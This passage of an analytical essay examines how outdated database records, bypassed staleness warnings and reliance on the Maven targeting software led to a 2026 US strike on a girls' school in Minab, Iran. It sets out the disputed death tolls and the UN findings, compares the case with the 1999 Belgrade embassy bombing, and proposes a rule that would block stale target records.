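MIDB and MARS both displayed notices that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises CNN's account of how staff dealt with these notices, which is the fullest available. In the final stage before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts therefore updated the "high-level" targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could directly threaten American forces. Many lower-level records, including the school's, were still out of date when the war began. A satellite image from December 2025 showed what looked like a crowd playing in the schoolyard, so a fresh check would probably have exposed the error.

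Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the notices and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets. The commanders had been notified that the records were old, but no published account shows that any of them knew the building was a school.

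The analysts' order of work made sense for protecting American troops. A mobile launcher can drive away within the hour, so its record goes out of date fastest. Buildings don't move, so checking their records is easier to postpone. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. Planners could have struck the structures they had confirmed and waited to strike the rest until someone had checked a new image.

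Waiting could have lost the surprise that an opening attack depends on and given the Guards time to move people and equipment out of the base. A commander would have had to weigh these risks against the chance that the record was wrong. At the invented rate of change used earlier for ageing records, that chance is about one in four after ten years.

Two other checks might have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether Central Command requested it. The military also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but their number had fallen by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department. Central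 Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Torpey's summary, no member of these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

### The strike and the death toll

Iranian officials said two missiles landed in quick succession, and Bloomberg identified them as Tomahawks, which are American cruise missiles. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. This fits the account of an outdated record, since the missiles would have gone where the planners sent them.

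Counts of the dead differ:

- Iranian officials in Geneva said in March that the strike had killed 168 children, as CP24 (2026) reported.
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults in the version Cohen cites, but 168 people in total in the version Gulf News cites.
- American public radio reported at least 165 civilian deaths in March, in an article carried by Michigan Public (2026).
- Amnesty International counted 156 dead, more than 120 of them children.
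- Airwars listed 157 people by name, 123 of them children, in work described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

The UN mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. It counted 22 at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab, the same as Amnesty's figure. The reported death tolls may differ partly because of confusion over whether Iran's figure of 168 refers to children or to everyone killed. If it refers to everyone, it is only 12 above Amnesty's.

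### The unpublished investigation

Within days, the U.S. military had strong evidence of what had happened. By 5 March its investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, and within a week analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and how much damage it did. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command.

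That officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May, its commander told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months.

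The third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They connected it to an earlier DIA assessment, which found that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had done less damage than President Trump claimed, and after which the agency's director lost his job. Another U.S. official told Cohen that the Pentagon meant the independent investigation to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April came from the work of tracing failures that went back years.

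Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. The analyst's 2019 remarks had failed to reach the people who needed them because two computer systems were not connected, but officials restricted the interview findings on purpose.

The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The mission considered the United States' failure to do so worse than negligence, because American forces had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

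Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States intentionally targeted a school building. This wording could be misread to mean that the attackers knew it was a school. The mission found that the building was the aim point and that the attackers were reckless about what it might be, which they could have been without knowing it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

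According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fully fit the other accounts, because information about a person's whereabouts would normally be recent, not from 2013. Both accounts could be true if planners had a new report about the base and an old map of its buildings, but only the unpublished investigation could settle the question.

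### Whether automation contributed

In March, within two weeks of the strike, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. At that point, people briefed on the inquiry still could not say who had failed to verify the data. The evidence supports the officials on the origin of the error, because the building had become a school and the analyst's remarks had gone astray by 2019, long before anyone used software to plan this campaign.

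Officials who had taken part in the internal review told Bloomberg in September that there were three failures, which were bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven, a system that merges intelligence and helps rank targets. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. An officer who believes that software is checking the dates has less reason to check them, which is a form of automation bias.

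Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some. These additions suggest that such a check was technically possible before the war, but they don't show that Palantir had promised one. The automatic comparison with Google Maps mentioned earlier would probably have caught this error too.

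Other critics blame the pace of the strikes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Bloomberg's sources said left less time for additional confirmation. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target, and that because software combined so much of the intelligence, a design flaw could have outsized effects.

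The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the record survived years of unhurried reviews. But the databases required a fresh check just before the war and the staff did not have time to do one, which is the strongest support for it. The pressure came from Pentagon leaders who wanted targets, and leaders can apply it without any software. Maven, however, made it practical to ask for so many targets at once, which left less time for each. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know how many old records the same staff had rechecked in earlier, slower campaigns.

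Shanahan had little patience with either excuse. He told the Los Angeles Times that nothing justifies a command's failure to verify its intelligence.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Much of this can happen without modern AI, as an older American mistake shows. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding at least 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

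CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a congressional committee that July. CIA officers had the arms agency's correct street address but did not know where on the street it was. One officer estimated its position from building numbers on parallel streets, a method meant for finding one's way on the ground, and picked the wrong building. Reviewers then checked the location against military and intelligence databases, but these still placed the embassy in another part of the city, at the address it had left in 1996, so the check did not reveal the error. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases.

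Before the strike, an intelligence officer came to doubt that the building was the arms agency's headquarters and told colleagues, but no one who heard about the doubt stopped the attack. China's government did not accept the American explanation that the bombing was an accident.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the databases | Embassy still at its pre-1996 address | School still listed as part of a naval base |
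| Specific doubt | One officer questioned the building; the doubt did not stop the strike | One analyst recorded changes in an unconnected tool |
| General warning | None reported | Both databases called for updates before use |
| Pace | The only target the CIA nominated in the campaign | More than 1,000 targets in the first day |
| Public explanation | CIA director testified within 11 weeks | None after almost nine months |

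The CIA had only one target to identify in Belgrade and still got it wrong, so a slower pace does not guarantee a careful check. Tenet admitted that database maintenance had suffered because the intelligence workforce was spread too thin. Shanahan said much the same of targeting staff a generation later. The main difference, shown in the third row, is that reviewers in 1999 had no reason to think the databases were wrong, while in 2026 the databases displayed a reason to doubt them on the screen.

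### Warnings that someone must answer

The notices in MIDB and MARS were a basic way to make uncertainty explicit, but commanders could approve a strike without resolving them. The notices also seem to have covered Iranian targets in general, so they could not distinguish the school from the many sites that had not changed. The analyst's 2019 remarks were specific enough to do that, but they were in another system.

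Connecting the systems would address the first weakness. A database could address the second by blocking the release of any record above a certain age for a strike until a named officer had attached a recent observation or accepted the risk in writing, with a reason. The written exception is necessary because some targets, such as a launcher about to fire, must be struck immediately. Investigators could also use it to see who had accepted the risk and why.

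Such a rule takes time, though perhaps less than commanders fear. Suppose 1,000 records need a new check, each check takes half an hour, and 25 analysts work ten hours a day. They would complete 500 checks a day and finish in two days. A commander who could not wait that long could strike the first 500 targets checked and leave the others until the next day. Real checks may take much longer, especially if analysts need new images, so they would do well to start with buildings close to homes, schools and clinics.

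The rule would not have prevented the Belgrade bombing, because the databases there contained no warning for anyone to answer. It also would not stop a senior commander who was determined to sign. Officers facing hundreds of exceptions might approve them all without reading them, unless the military tested them by planting errors in the queue.

Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing practice can make that error faster. He added that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

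The same rule would hold back the launch order at the river until an officer had entered when someone last searched the southern bank. If the entry was "never", the commander could still decide to cross there. But the battalion that had put its anti-tank missiles on the last boats would see the entry in its orders and could move them to the first boats.
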